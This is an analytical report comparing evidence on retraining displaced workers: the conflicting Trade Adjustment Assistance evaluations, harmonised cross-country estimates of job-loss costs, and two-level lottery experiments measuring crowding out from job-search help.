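Trade Adjustment Assistance, an older American programme, can be studied over a longer period. It pays for retraining, usually for up to two years, and extends unemployment benefits for workers who lose their jobs because of imports or offshoring. These workers are in a similar position to those displaced by machines, because demand for their old work has often disappeared permanently.

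*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), an evaluation for the US Department of Labor, found heavy losses. It compared participants in 26 states with similar unemployed factory workers from the same areas. Most of the participants had lost their jobs around 2005 and 2006.

| Year after claiming benefits | Participants' earnings | Comparison group's earnings | Difference | Difference in weeks worked |
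|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,053 | $15,728 | −$12,674 | −19.4 |
| 2 | $9,574 | $22,561 | −$12,987 | −18.9 |
| 3 | $13,548 | $20,999 | −$7,451 | −9.0 |
| 4 | $15,917 | $19,189 | −$3,273 | −2.0 |

Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education and training, compared with 6 weeks in the comparison group, and earned $37,133 less over the four years. Extra unemployment payments offset about $11,000 of that loss in the first three years. To recover the lost earnings by the tenth year, participants would have had to earn about $6,200 a year more than the comparison group in each of the six remaining years.

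Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found almost the opposite: workers who qualified for the programme were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. The 2022 version reports the same figure. Hyman relied on how the Department of Labor handles applications. Workers from a plant apply as a group, and an investigator decides whether trade cost them their jobs. Officials assign cases largely by workload, and some investigators are more lenient than others, so similar workers in the same industry can get different decisions by luck.

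Workers whose investigator approved 10 percentage points more of their other cases were about 6 points more likely to win approval themselves. Suppose those workers went on to earn $600 a year more. Since leniency changed the decision for only 6% of them,

effect of approval = $600 ÷ 0.06 = $10,000 a year

Hyman estimates an average earnings gain of $10,256 a year from the second year to the tenth. About two thirds of the gain came from working more and the rest from higher pay. The gain was largest soon after training and had disappeared by the tenth year.

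### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of comparison accounts for much of the conflict. When Hyman simply compares approved and rejected workers, without using which investigator handled each case, the same data show a loss of $964 a year. Workers from plants hurt by trade may have had worse prospects in ways that no survey records, and Schochet and colleagues acknowledge that their two groups may have differed in such ways. If so, matching would make the programme look worse than it was.

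Another part of the explanation is who enrols. Only about half of eligible workers took part, and those who quickly found jobs had little reason to enrol. More than 80% of participants used up their ordinary unemployment benefits, compared with about 45% of the comparison group. Among people who had used up their benefits, Schochet and colleagues found that the programme had raised employment by the end of the fourth year but had no effect on earnings. They treat this as the most favourable estimate, because the offer of training may lead people to stay unemployed longer. Hyman's method avoids the problem by comparing workers regardless of whether they enrolled.

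Selective enrolment can't fully explain the loss, however. If the workers with the best prospects had simply stayed out of the programme, eligible workers who did not take part should have done better than similar workers elsewhere, but Schochet and colleagues found no difference. Among all eligible workers, the closest equivalent to Hyman's group, they still found about half the loss, or roughly $18,600 over four years.

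Hyman finds the largest gains soon after training ends, at about the time when Schochet and colleagues still find losses. The length of follow-up therefore does not fully explain why their results differ, although four years is certainly too short to judge courses that can last two.

The recession that began in December 2007 probably matters more. Many people in the comparison group were back in work before it started, while trainees finished their courses during it. Participants who claimed unemployment benefits in 2006 or later were compared with people who also had to look for work in a worse job market, and for these participants the programme made no difference to employment or earnings in the fourth year. Hyman's data cover two decades of layoffs, including both good and bad years for the economy.

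One weakness of Hyman's result is its size. If half of the approved workers enrolled and approval did nothing for the others, each participant gained about $20,500 a year, three quarters of the $26,880 these workers had earned before. Hyman infers from the low take-up that the headline figure understates what training does for people who enrol. But so large a gain from a year or two of mostly vocational training is also a reason to suspect that lenient and strict investigators' cases differed in some unmeasured way. Hyman checked workers' and plants' earlier characteristics and found very little sign of this.

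The annual and total figures are also hard to reconcile. Nine years at $10,256 comes to about $92,000, far more than the $50,000 total, even after subtracting the earnings lost during training. The two calculations treat people who disappear from the records differently, which may explain part of the gap.

The studies also cover somewhat different workers. Investigators' leniency matters only in borderline cases, so Hyman's estimate doesn't cover workers whom every investigator would have approved. His data come from 24 states and the District of Columbia, without Michigan or Ohio, and mostly from stand-alone plants in rural areas. Hyman also found that in areas with high unemployment, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market, but Schochet and colleagues found very small effects on mobility.

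Hyman's method protects better against selection bias, so the programme probably did more good than the 2012 evaluation suggests, though the benefit may be less than $50,000 per worker. In both studies, workers first gave up a lot of income. After accounting for that and the cost to taxpayers, Hyman estimates an annual return to society of 0% to 9%, depending on how much harm the necessary taxes do.

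### Which kinds of retraining do better

Longer courses may produce more lasting gains. Hyman found that earnings gains did not fade in states where workers typically trained for longer than in the median state. He suspects that short courses teach skills that soon go out of date. But states that pay for long courses may also have better colleges or stronger economies, which could explain the lasting gains.

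Whether trainees find work in the occupation they trained for also seems to matter. Among people who had trained for an occupation under Trade Adjustment Assistance and were working in the fourth year, only 37% were in that occupation. The share was more than half for those who had trained as healthcare practitioners, production workers or transport workers, and about a third for those who had taken office and administrative courses. People who did get a job in their new field earned about as much per hour as the comparison group, while trainees as a whole earned less. Some of those who found work in their field may have been more employable anyway, but the figures suggest that a displaced claims clerk would do well to check how many of a course's former trainees now work in the field.

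Involving an employer from the start can make retraining more likely to succeed. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, apprenticeships had the highest rate of success, and they still did well in a matched comparison. But employers choose their apprentices, and presumably choose people who would do well elsewhere too. Few displaced Americans get this kind of training. Apprenticeships made up just 2% of training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act in 2023–24, and paid on-the-job training made up less than 10%. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, less than 1% of workers enrolled in any training at work.

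Retraining looks least promising for older workers. Schochet and colleagues found that by the middle of the third year, participants under 30 no longer did significantly worse than their comparison group, while older groups were still behind after four years. Older workers also have less time to recover the earnings they lose during a course. As an alternative, the programme offered people over 50 wage insurance, which paid up to half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. A worker who takes a lower-paid job at once avoids lock-in. Schochet and colleagues found signs that wage insurance raised earnings, though very few people in their sample used it. Jacobs and Canedy cite later research in which it raised employment in the short run and total earnings in the long run.

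Delay also harms displaced workers. About 27% of participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance had claimed unemployment benefits more than 90 days before they became eligible for the programme, often because officials had yet to approve their plant's application. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) makes speed one of three principles for helping people whom AI displaces. A similar application system would be hard to use for these workers, because an investigator can look up a firm's imports but would struggle to tell which layoffs were due to software.

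The number of workers who use a retraining programme doesn't show whether it helps them. Participation among workers eligible for Trade Adjustment Assistance ranged from under 30% in some US states to over 80% in others, and only about half of participants received training that the programme paid for. A state with high participation may have better courses, or it may just have told more people about the benefits. Similarly, the number of people who use SkillsFuture Credit, Singapore's training subsidy, shows how popular it is but not whether the courses help.

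### Can the country explain the difference?

The main estimates look like this side by side.

| Study | Workers | Compared with | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer | Austria, unemployed people from routine jobs, 2000–13 | Job-finding without or before training | Until the next job, minus time on the course | Faster job-finding, generally lower wages |
| Hyman and colleagues | United States, trainees from AI-exposed jobs, 2012–23 | Matched jobseekers who got only job-search help | Three quarters after the programme | +$1,470 a quarter |
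| Schochet and colleagues | United States, factory workers displaced by trade, mostly 2005–06 | Matched unemployed factory workers | Four years after claiming benefits | −$37,133 in total |
| Hyman | United States, workers displaced by trade, 1990–2011 | Similar workers with stricter investigators | Ten years after the decision | About +$50,000 in total |

The last two rows show a large loss and a large gain for the same programme in the same country, and within one American study the return for AI-exposed workers tripled in a few years. The first two rows are therefore not enough to conclude that American retraining leads to better pay and Austrian retraining to worse.

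The way researchers count can produce such differences even if the country has no effect. Without training, a hypothetical worker would be out of work for six months and then earn $8,000 a quarter. With training, she would spend nine months on a course and three months looking for a job, and then earn $9,000 a quarter. The four studies would score her course roughly as follows.

| Measure | Without training | With training | Verdict |
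|---|---|---|---|
| Time out of work, minus the course (Austria) | 6 months | 3 months | Finds work twice as fast |
| Earnings per quarter once back in work (AI-exposed trainees) | $8,000 | $9,000 | Gains $1,000 a quarter |
| Total earnings over four years (2012 trade evaluation) | $112,000 | $108,000 | Loses $4,000 |
| Total earnings over ten years (Hyman's trade study) | $304,000 | $324,000 | Gains $20,000 |

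The same course would appear to fail in a country that used the third measure and to succeed in a country that used any of the others.

Countries also differ in whom they train. Austria spent 0.44% of GDP on training in 2016 and the United States spent 0.03%, according to OECD figures that Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer quote. Austrian caseworkers can therefore send a much broader group of people on courses. This means Austria could show smaller average gains than the United States, as Finland could compared with Greece, even if its courses are just as good.

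Researchers therefore cannot attribute any of the differences between these estimates to the country. They could rule out some of the other explanations with existing records. The Austrian registers contain daily employment and yearly income up to 2016, so researchers could calculate total earnings for several years after a job loss, as the 2012 American evaluation did. The American training records would need links to longer earnings histories. Even with the same measure, a three-month course in Austria and a two-year course in the United States would still be different treatments. A fair test would compare courses of similar length for workers of similar age, from similar jobs, looking for work in similar economic conditions.

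## Comparing displaced workers' losses by one method

The Austrian and American retraining studies cover different workers and count gains in different ways. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) removed most differences of this kind to study a related question, how much workers lose when their employer closes or cuts staff. They applied the same definitions, sample rules and statistical method to employment records from Austria, Denmark, France, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Sweden.

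These estimates are a better benchmark than a re-employment rate because they include a comparison group. But that group is workers who were not displaced, rather than displaced workers who got no help. The estimates therefore show how much workers lose when they are displaced under each country's policies, not how much those policies reduce the loss.

### From a layoff to a percentage

Bertheau and colleagues count workers as displaced if they left an employer in a year when the workplace closed or its employment fell by at least 30%. The workers had to be 50 or younger, with at least three years in the job, and the workplace had to have at least 50 employees. The study excludes anyone the employer rehired within five years. It also excludes layoffs in which more than 20% of workers moved together to another firm, since these are probably mergers or outsourcing.

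They then paired each displaced worker with someone of the same sex, in the same industry and year, who had a similar estimated risk of displacement. The estimate used age, time in the job, employer size, and earnings two and three years before the layoff. Workers who lost a job in a mass layoff could not serve as matches, but those who left for any other reason could, even if they left soon afterwards.

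The event-study equation compares the two groups before and after the layoff:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + γₖ + θₖ × Dᵢ + β × ageᵢₜ² + rᵢₜ

Here y is the earnings of worker i in year t, and k is the number of years since the layoff, from −5 to 5. The term α allows for each worker's usual earnings, λ for the calendar year, and γ for anything that happens to displaced workers and their matches alike. D is 1 for a displaced worker and 0 for a match, and r is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. That leaves θ as the effect of job loss, measured relative to the third year before the layoff. For the fifth year afterwards, it is roughly

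θ₅ = change in displaced workers' earnings − change in their matches' earnings

Suppose displaced workers and their matches both earned €30,000 three years before the layoff. Five years after it, the displaced workers earn €29,000 and their matches €32,500. The displaced workers' pay has fallen by only 3%, but their estimated loss is the €3,500 gap between the groups, or about 12% of what they used to earn. This estimate is fair if the two groups' earnings would have kept moving in parallel without the layoff, as they did before it.

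### What workers lose

The last column of the table uses a stricter comparison group, whose members had to stay with the same employer throughout.

| Country | Earnings after 1 year | Earnings after 5 years | Chance of being in work after 5 years | Daily wage after 5 years, if in work | Earnings after 5 years, stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points | −8% | −20% |
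| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points | −4% | −25% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points | −7% | −25% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points | −12% | −36% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points | −5% | −27% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points | −7% | −77% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points | −17% | −51% |

Bertheau and colleagues round these losses to 10% in Denmark and Sweden and 30% in Italy, Spain and Portugal. In the unrounded figures, the southern European losses are about two and a half times the Scandinavian ones.

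Most of the difference between countries comes from whether people work at all. Italy's loss is 16 points larger than Denmark's, and its fall in employment is 14 points larger, while the wages of those who find work fall by similar amounts in both countries. Spain is partly an exception, because Spaniards who find work also take a large cut in pay. In southern Europe, people who leave work and don't return within the five years account for 75–80% of the fall in employment, and they are disproportionately women.

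Much of displaced workers' wage loss comes from moving to employers that pay everyone less. This accounts for about a third of the loss in Spain and all of it in Portugal. Retraining might do little about this loss unless it helps people get jobs at better-paying firms.

Southern records also miss many public-sector jobs, and only Sweden's records include self-employment. Bertheau and colleagues tested an extreme case by counting every public employee in Denmark, Sweden and France as out of work. Employment still fell about twice as much in southern Europe, compared with three to four times as much in the main results. The results barely changed when they reclassified only the kinds of public job that southern records probably miss, or when they removed self-employment from the Swedish figures. Removing self-employment makes the records comparable, but an Italian who loses a factory job and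 opens a shop still counts as having no work. If displaced Italians become self-employed more often than displaced Swedes, Italy's loss is smaller than it looks.

### When Denmark looked worse than Italy

A comparison of separate national studies would have put displaced workers' losses lower in Italy than in Denmark. *The Unequal Cost of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022), a working paper, lists two earlier Italian studies that both put the loss after five years at 9%, and two Danish studies that put it at 12% and 23%. Estimates for France alone ranged from 16% to 36%.

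One of the Italian studies, by Leombruni, Razzolini and Serti, looked at plant closures between 1989 and 1994 in firms of any size. Bennett and Ouazad, who found the 23% loss in Denmark, studied men whose employers had at least 30 staff and cut at least 30% of them. Timing alone doesn't explain the low Italian figure, because Italian workers in the harmonised data lost about 25% even in the 1990s. Their loss grew to about 40% in the 2010s as more of them ended up in low-paid temporary jobs. Bertheau and colleagues did not apply the older studies' rules one at a time, so it is unclear which difference contributed most to reversing the order.

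Using the same method for every country makes the results comparable, but the ranking still depends on the method chosen. In the main results, sampling error leaves the order of the top three countries (Sweden, Denmark and France) uncertain, but the other four places are firm. Under the stricter comparison, however, Portugal overtakes Austria, Spain overtakes Italy, and the gap between Portugal and Denmark shrinks from 13 points to 2.

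The main version is probably the better guide to how much displaced workers lose, because nobody knows on the day of a layoff which of the remaining workers will stay for five more years. The stricter version compares displaced workers only with those who did stay, which makes the loss look much larger in a country where many jobs end anyway.

### Do different workers explain the gaps?

If displaced Italians were simply harder to employ than displaced Danes, Italy could have larger losses even with identical policies. To test this, Bertheau and colleagues estimated how losses after three years vary with workers' age, sex, time in the job and pay, with the size and pay level of their employer, and with economic conditions. They then split each country's gap with Denmark into two parts:

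gap = (difference in characteristics × effect of those characteristics) + unexplained part

In the January 2022 paper, characteristics explained none of Italy's 17-point gap. Based on characteristics alone, Italian losses would have been 1 point smaller than Danish ones. The researchers therefore looked to labour-market institutions for an explanation. But the result for Italy changed in a later version, *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022), revised in February 2023.

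| Country | Gap with Denmark in the revised version, points | Explained, January 2022 | Explained, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 9.9 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Portugal | 14.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Italy | 16.6 | −1.0 | 7.3 |
| Spain | 21.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The revised analysis adds workers' industry, but the change for Italy comes almost entirely from the workers' own characteristics. The published article still states that characteristics do not explain much of the difference between countries. That is true of Spain, but characteristics explain the whole gap for Austria and nearly half the gap for Italy. Like Mandon's gaps in AI preparedness, the unexplained part reflects not only policy but also factors such as housing costs or unrecorded work.

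### The link with active spending

The abstract of the 2022 working paper went further than the later versions. It stated that the use of active labour-market policies "predicts a significant portion" of the differences in losses between countries. To reach this result, Bertheau and colleagues estimated the loss after three years separately for each country and each year of layoffs, which gave them 132 observations. They then related it to the active share of labour-market spending:

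effect of job loss on earnings = a + b × active share + other conditions

Because the effect is negative, a positive b means losses are smaller where the active share is higher. The estimate of b was 0.44 with no other conditions in the equation and 0.50 with a full set. At 0.50, an active share 10 percentage points higher goes with a loss 5 points smaller, about a quarter of the average loss of 21.5%.

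The 0.50 figure is more persuasive because its equation includes country and year effects, so it depends on whether losses shrank in a country when its active share rose. Bertheau and colleagues also controlled for unemployment, total labour-market spending, employment protection and union coverage, among other things. They call the finding "only descriptive", and that caution is justified for several reasons.

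A recession can by itself make displaced workers' losses grow as the active share falls, much as it can distort regressions on national unemployment. Suppose a country spends 1% of GDP on programmes and 1% on benefits, so its active share is 50%. In a recession, spending on benefits doubles and the active share drops to 33%. Displaced workers also find fewer vacancies, and their losses grow from 20% to 28%. The slope between the two years is 8 ÷ 17, or about 0.5 points of extra loss for each point the active share falls, although the programmes have not changed and may have no effect at all. Controlling for unemployment and total spending should remove some of this distortion, but perhaps not all.

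Another problem is that the 132 observations come from only seven countries. The estimate of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.20. With seven countries, a suitable margin of error is about 2.45 times the standard error, so b could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. The estimate fell to 0.24 when a statistical procedure called Lasso chose which conditions to include.

In the same equation, losses were 8 points larger where unemployment benefits replaced 10 points more of a worker's former pay. This link is statistically at least as strong as the one for active spending. Bertheau and colleagues do not regard benefits as an important predictor, partly because Lasso did not select them. But anyone who treats the link with active spending as proof that active programmes work should explain why the link with benefits does not prove that generous benefits do harm.

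The link is also implausibly large if programmes help only their participants. If a 10-point rise in the active share puts an extra tenth of displaced workers into a programme, reducing the average loss by 5 points would require raising each extra participant's earnings by half of their former pay (5 ÷ 0.10 = 50%). The American trainees from AI-exposed jobs gained about 14%. Job-search help that reached nearly all displaced workers could reduce the average loss by the same amount with a smaller gain per person, but the estimates for employment services are too imprecise to show whether it did.

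### Is it the training?

Bertheau and colleagues report that spending on training drives the relationship. They split the active share into four parts and estimated a slope for each:

| Type of spending | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Public employment services | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Employment subsidies | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Other programmes | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Training stands out because its slope is estimated precisely, but the slope for employment services is almost the same size and the one for subsidies is larger. The data are therefore consistent with training being more useful than the other programmes, equally useful or less useful.

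The evidence for training is better when spending is measured as a share of GDP. An extra 0.1% of GDP spent on training was associated with losses about 1.1 points smaller. Spending on this measure and losses both rise in a recession, which tends to hide a benefit from training rather than create a false one. But the separate links between training spending and days worked, and between training spending and wages, were not clearly different from zero. The result is a good reason to test whether training reduces displaced workers' losses, but seven countries are too few to answer the question.

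The claim about active spending no longer appears in the abstract of a version dated 16 May 2022, *The unequal consequences of job loss across countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022). The article published in 2023 keeps the estimates of losses and refers readers to the working paper for analysis of "the potential role of institutions". Omitting the result does not amount to retracting it, and one of the researchers still describes the link as strong and robust in a November 2023 blog post, *Long term effects of losing a job are less severe* (Lombardi, 2023), while noting that it is a correlation.

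In that post, Lombardi also predicted that losses might be somewhat larger in Finland, which was not in the study, than in Sweden and Denmark, because Finland spends less on active policies and its caseworkers have more clients.

### Fourteen countries and the energy transition

The OECD has since applied a similar design to 14 countries, adding Australia, Canada, Germany and others but leaving out Italy. It examined whether workers lose more when they are displaced from industries with high greenhouse gas emissions. In *Job displacement in high-emission industries*, Barreto, Fluchtmann and colleagues report that these workers lost 36% of their earnings over six years on average, compared with 29% for workers displaced from other industries.

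The background paper, *The ‘Clean Energy Transition’ and the Cost of Job Displacement* (2024), divides the energy-intensive industries into three groups. Losses were largest in heavy manufacturing, at 38%, while transport workers lost about as much as people outside these industries. Differences in the workers and firms explain at least half of the extra loss. For example, displaced workers in energy-intensive industries tend to be older and to have worked for firms that paid unusually well.

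The extra loss varies widely by country. In Hungary, displaced energy-supply workers lost 28 points more than other displaced workers, but in Norway and Sweden they lost about 10 points less. Many of these national figures are based on few people. Denmark's records cover its entire workforce, yet only 33 displaced energy workers met the criteria. The OECD left six of the 14 countries out of its energy-supply results because they had too few displaced workers or too few firms.

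Across all industries, losses in Hungary, Portugal and Spain were around twice those in Australia, Germany and Sweden. Barreto and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how hard it is to find another job and how well the labour market works, and consider effective policies a likely reason. The size of a country's losses cannot confirm this interpretation.

The levels of loss also differ between the two harmonised studies. The OECD found an average first-year loss of 52% outside the energy-intensive industries, while the average across Bertheau and colleagues' seven countries is 31%. The OECD included smaller workplaces and people with two years in the job, and it covered different countries and years. A table should therefore not mix figures from the two studies.

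### A new ranking

A 2026 draft by Lombardi, Barreto and colleagues, *Mass layoffs across 15 economies reveal unequal reallocation costs*, casts more doubt on the ranking of countries. It brought together researchers from both earlier projects and added Italy to the OECD's 14 countries. In high-emission industries, the average loss over five years was 42% in Denmark, 37% in Sweden, 35% in Finland and 30% in Germany. In the draft's chart, Italy has the smallest loss of all 15 countries, and Spain's loss is also smaller than Germany's.

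This again reverses the order of Italy and Denmark, and high-emission industries do not explain the reversal. Italian workers lost the same in those industries as elsewhere. Danish workers lost about 31% outside those industries, which is 11 points less than within them but still more than Italian workers lost. Spain's good result also conflicts with the OECD's earlier finding that Spanish losses were about twice Swedish ones. Portugal, by contrast, does badly in all three studies.

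The new study includes workers up to age 60 and averages losses over five years instead of measuring them in the fifth, but it is not obvious that either change could move Italy from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. The study is still a draft with placeholders for some results, so the two published studies deserve more weight for now. Even so, it would be unwise to call Denmark a model for displaced workers based on its rank until someone explains the conflict between the studies.

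The draft doesn't support Lombardi's prediction about Finland either. Finnish losses are smaller than Danish ones and no larger than Swedish ones, both in high-emission industries and elsewhere, despite Finland's lower active spending.

### What a study of automation would need

The closest multi-country work on automation, *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2022), measures how robots affected moves into and out of jobs, rather than displaced workers' losses. It covers 16 European countries between 2000 and 2017. Overall, robots slightly reduced the rate at which people left jobs and slightly increased the rate at which they found them. The effects were generally larger in countries with low or average labour costs, so the same technology may cause shocks of different sizes in different countries.

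Yakymovych (2022), in *Consequences of job loss for routine workers*, offers a design that other countries could copy. Using Swedish records, he compared workers displaced from routine jobs with workers displaced from other jobs. Repeated under the same rules elsewhere, this would give for each country

extra loss = routine workers' loss − other displaced workers' loss

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that increases losses for all displaced workers in a country, such as a shortage of vacancies. It would also remove the benefit of any policy that helps them all equally, so researchers would need to report both losses as well as the difference. Some countries could not take part because their employment records do not include occupations.

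Mass layoffs may also be the wrong event to study. If an insurer with 100 staff replaces ten claims clerks with software, its workforce shrinks by 10%. That is below the 30% that the harmonised studies require, so none of the ten would count as displaced. A 23-year-old whom the insurer would otherwise have hired would not count either. Lowering the threshold would capture more of the clerks, but also more people who left by choice, unless the records include the reason for leaving. In Bertheau and colleagues' data, only the Italian and Spanish records include it.

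## From programme effects to the effect of a national policy

A country can run an excellent retraining course and still do little for displaced workers as a group, because few of them take it or because its graduates get jobs that other people would have had. Evaluations like those that Card and colleagues collected estimate the effect on participants. The national gain depends on three other numbers as well:

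extra jobs = workers affected × share who take part × programme effect × (1 − share crowded out)

Two more invented countries, C and D, each have 100,000 displaced workers. In both, a quarter of participants' extra jobs come at other people's expense (crowding out).

| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of displaced workers who train | 20% | 50% |
| Programme effect | 8 points | 4 points |
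| Extra jobs among participants | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Jobs that other people lose | 400 | 500 |
| Extra jobs in the country | 1,200 | 1,500 |

Country C has the better programme, but D gains more jobs because it trains two and a half times as many people. The order also depends on crowding out. If the crowding-out share were 40% in D, its gain would fall to 1,200 and the two countries would tie. Regressions of unemployment on spending are meant to capture the total effect directly, but they are too imprecise to settle such a comparison, so researchers have designed experiments that measure crowding out.

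### How an ordinary trial misses the losers

Suppose 100 people in a town are looking for work and employers have 40 jobs to fill. Without a programme, 40 of them find work. With a programme, 50 people chosen by lottery get help with their applications. Of these, 25 find work, compared with 15 of the other 50. The effect measured in a trial would be 20 percentage points (50% minus 30%), although the total number of people who find work is the same as without the programme.

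The trial overstates the participants' gain, which is 10 points, because the programme has lowered employment in the comparison group. It also leaves out that group's loss. Researchers can detect these errors only by comparing the town with similar towns where nobody gets help.

The best experiments therefore use two lotteries. The first decides what share of jobseekers in each town will get an offer, and the second decides who gets one. In some towns the share is zero. If jobseekers without an offer do worse in towns with the programme than in towns without it, the difference is due to crowding out. This difference should grow as the share with an offer rises, because more people have an advantage over the rest.

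### France, Denmark and Sweden

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design in 235 French local labour markets. They sorted the areas into groups of five. In each group, one area offered the programme to no one, and the other four offered it to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of eligible jobseekers. Eligible jobseekers were under 30 and had at least two years of higher education, and most had been looking for work for six months or more. Private agencies gave each client a dedicated caseworker and weekly meetings. The agencies earned their full fee only if the client found a job lasting at least six months and was still in work six months later.

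In Denmark, two counties gave newly unemployed people born in the first half of the month a two-week job-search course and frequent meetings with a caseworker. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier, Muller and colleagues, 2018) compared people born in each half of the month with jobseekers in other counties, allowing for differences that existed a year earlier. The two counties had volunteered, so this evidence is weaker than the French evidence. Any local change in the job market that winter would distort the estimates.

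*Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2019) describes the Swedish experiment, which again used lotteries at both levels. Half of 72 employment offices offered extra meetings to about half of their newly unemployed clients. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| | France | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | In a stable job after 8 months | Left unemployment within 3 months | Left unemployment within 3 months |
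| People with an offer, against others in the same places | +2.5 | +9.2 | +3.4 |
| People without an offer, against places with no programme | −2.1 | −3.3 | −1.5 |
| People with an offer, against places with no programme | +0.4 | +5.9 | +1.8 |

An ordinary trial would have measured only the gap in the first row of results. In France, almost all of that gap came from losses among people without an offer, although the estimate of those losses is only marginally significant. Many people did not take up their offer. For every 1,000 who did, Crépon and colleagues estimate that the programme put an extra 36 into stable jobs, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 other eligible jobseekers in the same areas lost out on one. The net loss of 12 is well within the margin of error, so the programme may have had no effect on the total number of people in stable jobs. By 12 months, the participants' advantage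 had also disappeared.

The French researchers could not show that losses grew with the share of people offered help, but the experiment was a weak test of this. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers, so raising the share of these graduates offered help from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young jobseekers offered help by only 9.5 percentage points. Most of those offered help declined it.

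In Sweden, 53% of eligible people were in the group with an offer, so the average effect on everyone eligible was

0.53 × 1.8 − 0.47 × 1.5 = about 0.25 points

The margin of error is roughly 0.9 points, judging by the published standard errors, so this too could be zero. On these figures, other jobseekers' losses cancelled about three quarters of the gain in Sweden and more than half of it in Denmark. The 25% in the example of Countries C and D would be optimistic for job-search help, at least in the first few months.

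Cheung and colleagues checked whether offices had neglected the clients without an offer. Those clients had as many meetings as before, with caseworkers who were just as experienced and no busier. The people with extra meetings did not send more applications overall, but caseworkers pointed them to more vacancies and they applied for those, so they seem to have reached suitable jobs before the others.

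Other studies suggest that crowding out varies widely. Crépon and colleagues cite a British study of the New Deal for Young Unemployed that found no significant losses among ineligible people. Crépon and Premand (2018) found that each subsidised apprentice in Côte d'Ivoire added 0.74 to 0.77 of an apprenticeship place. The shortfall of about a quarter includes apprentices whom firms replaced, but also participants who gave up another apprenticeship.

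There is less evidence on training. Ferracci, Jolivet and van den Berg found that the effect of a French training programme shrank as the share of trained jobseekers in an area rose, which is what crowding out would produce. In principle, though, a course that qualifies people for jobs employers cannot fill should displace few other jobseekers.

### Why crowding out may be worse in a slump

When firms have few posts and many applicants, helping some people apply mostly changes who gets hired. The same help can fill posts that would otherwise stay empty if firms are struggling to recruit.

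In standard models of job search, there is no crowding out once firms have adjusted, because better applicants make hiring cheaper and firms open more vacancies. Crépon and colleagues instead use a model in which each extra worker adds less to a firm's output than the last, so firms create some new jobs but not enough for everyone. The shortfall is largest when demand is weak.

The evidence from both countries fits this second model. Crépon and colleagues found that in French regions with high unemployment, eligible people who did not take part lost 7.7 points after the 2008 recession began. They found no clear loss elsewhere. Cheung and colleagues divided the Swedish results by local unemployment. The last row below is a rough calculation that assumes 53% of people in each kind of area had an offer.

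| | Low unemployment | High unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| People with an offer, against others in the same places | +2.7 | +4.3 |
| People without an offer, against places with no programme | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| Average effect on everyone eligible | about +1.3 | about −0.7 |

An ordinary trial would have rated the programme higher in areas with high unemployment, where it probably did less good. The difference between 2.7 and 4.3 could be chance, but the difference in other jobseekers' losses is probably too large to be chance. Card and colleagues found that programmes are more likely to show positive effects in a recession, but some of that apparent success could likewise be harm to the comparison groups.

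Crowding out could shrink over time, since firms need a while to notice that hiring has become easier. In Sweden, vacancies were unchanged in the spring, when the experiment began, and somewhat higher in areas with the programme by the autumn, though the rise is only marginally significant. Experiments that last a few months may therefore overstate the losses from a permanent programme. But displaced workers can't always wait for firms to adjust. If automation removes many similar jobs in one area at once, they will be looking for work in the conditions where crowding out seems worst.

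### When a programme grows

None of the three experiments covered a whole country, so the Danish and Swedish researchers used models of the labour market to simulate national programmes. The main version of Cheung and colleagues' model predicts that offering the extra meetings to everyone would lower Sweden's unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points. If firms had not yet adjusted their vacancies during the experiment, the predicted fall is about 1 point. If jobseekers outside the experiment also lost out, unemployment could instead rise by about 0.1 points. They found little sign of such losses, but the range of predictions is wide for a programme with such good experimental evidence. In the published version, *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (2025), they stress that the conclusion depends on whom the programme displaces and how firms react.

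The programme effect may also fall as less suitable people join. Suppose Country C expands from 20,000 trainees to 50,000, and the course raises the employment rate of the additional 30,000 by only 3 points. The average effect drops from 8 points to 5, but the expansion adds 675 jobs (30,000 × 0.03 × 0.75). Country C's total rises to 1,875, which overtakes Country D's.

Good providers can be hard to find in large numbers. In July 2008, while the French experiment was still running, the ministry invited bids for a separate and more profitable counselling contract. The private agencies turned to the new work and almost stopped delivering the experimental programme. If a government expands several programmes at once, they may compete for the same teachers and caseworkers.

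Too many trainees may also enter the same occupation. If employers in a region cannot fill 300 electrician jobs a year, 200 new electricians need not take work from anyone, and an evaluation of those 200 would not show what happens when the course expands. If it grows to 1,000 places, at least 700 graduates will have to compete for other people's jobs or leave the trade, unless employers create new posts.

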